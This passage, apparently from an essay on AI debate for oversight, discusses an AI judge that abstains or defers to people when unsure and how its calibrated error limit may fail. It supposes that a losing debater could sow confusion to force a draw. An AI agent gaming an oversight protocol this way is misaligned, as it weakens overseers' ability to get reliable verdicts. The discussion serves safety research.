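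Declining to decide is safest when a wrong verdict would do more damage than a delay. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that looks for more evidence online when it is unsure and passes the case to a person if it is still unsure. Its developers use cases that people have already labelled to set how sure the judge must be before it decides, so that the error rate among the cases it decides stays below a chosen limit with high confidence. That limit may not hold for debaters in training, which would keep producing kinds of arguments that the labelled cases don't contain.

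A debater that expects to lose would also have a reason to create confusion if an undecided debate counted as a draw. The developer can prevent this by treating an undecided claim as one that nobody may rely on yet and giving no reward to the agent that made it. Honest agents would also go unrewarded when their claims are undecided. Buhl and colleagues accept a similar drawback in their safety case, where prover-estimator debate returns no answer if an argument is unstable. They point out that this causes no false outputs, but that the protocol isn't very useful if it happens on a large share of the questions people need answered.
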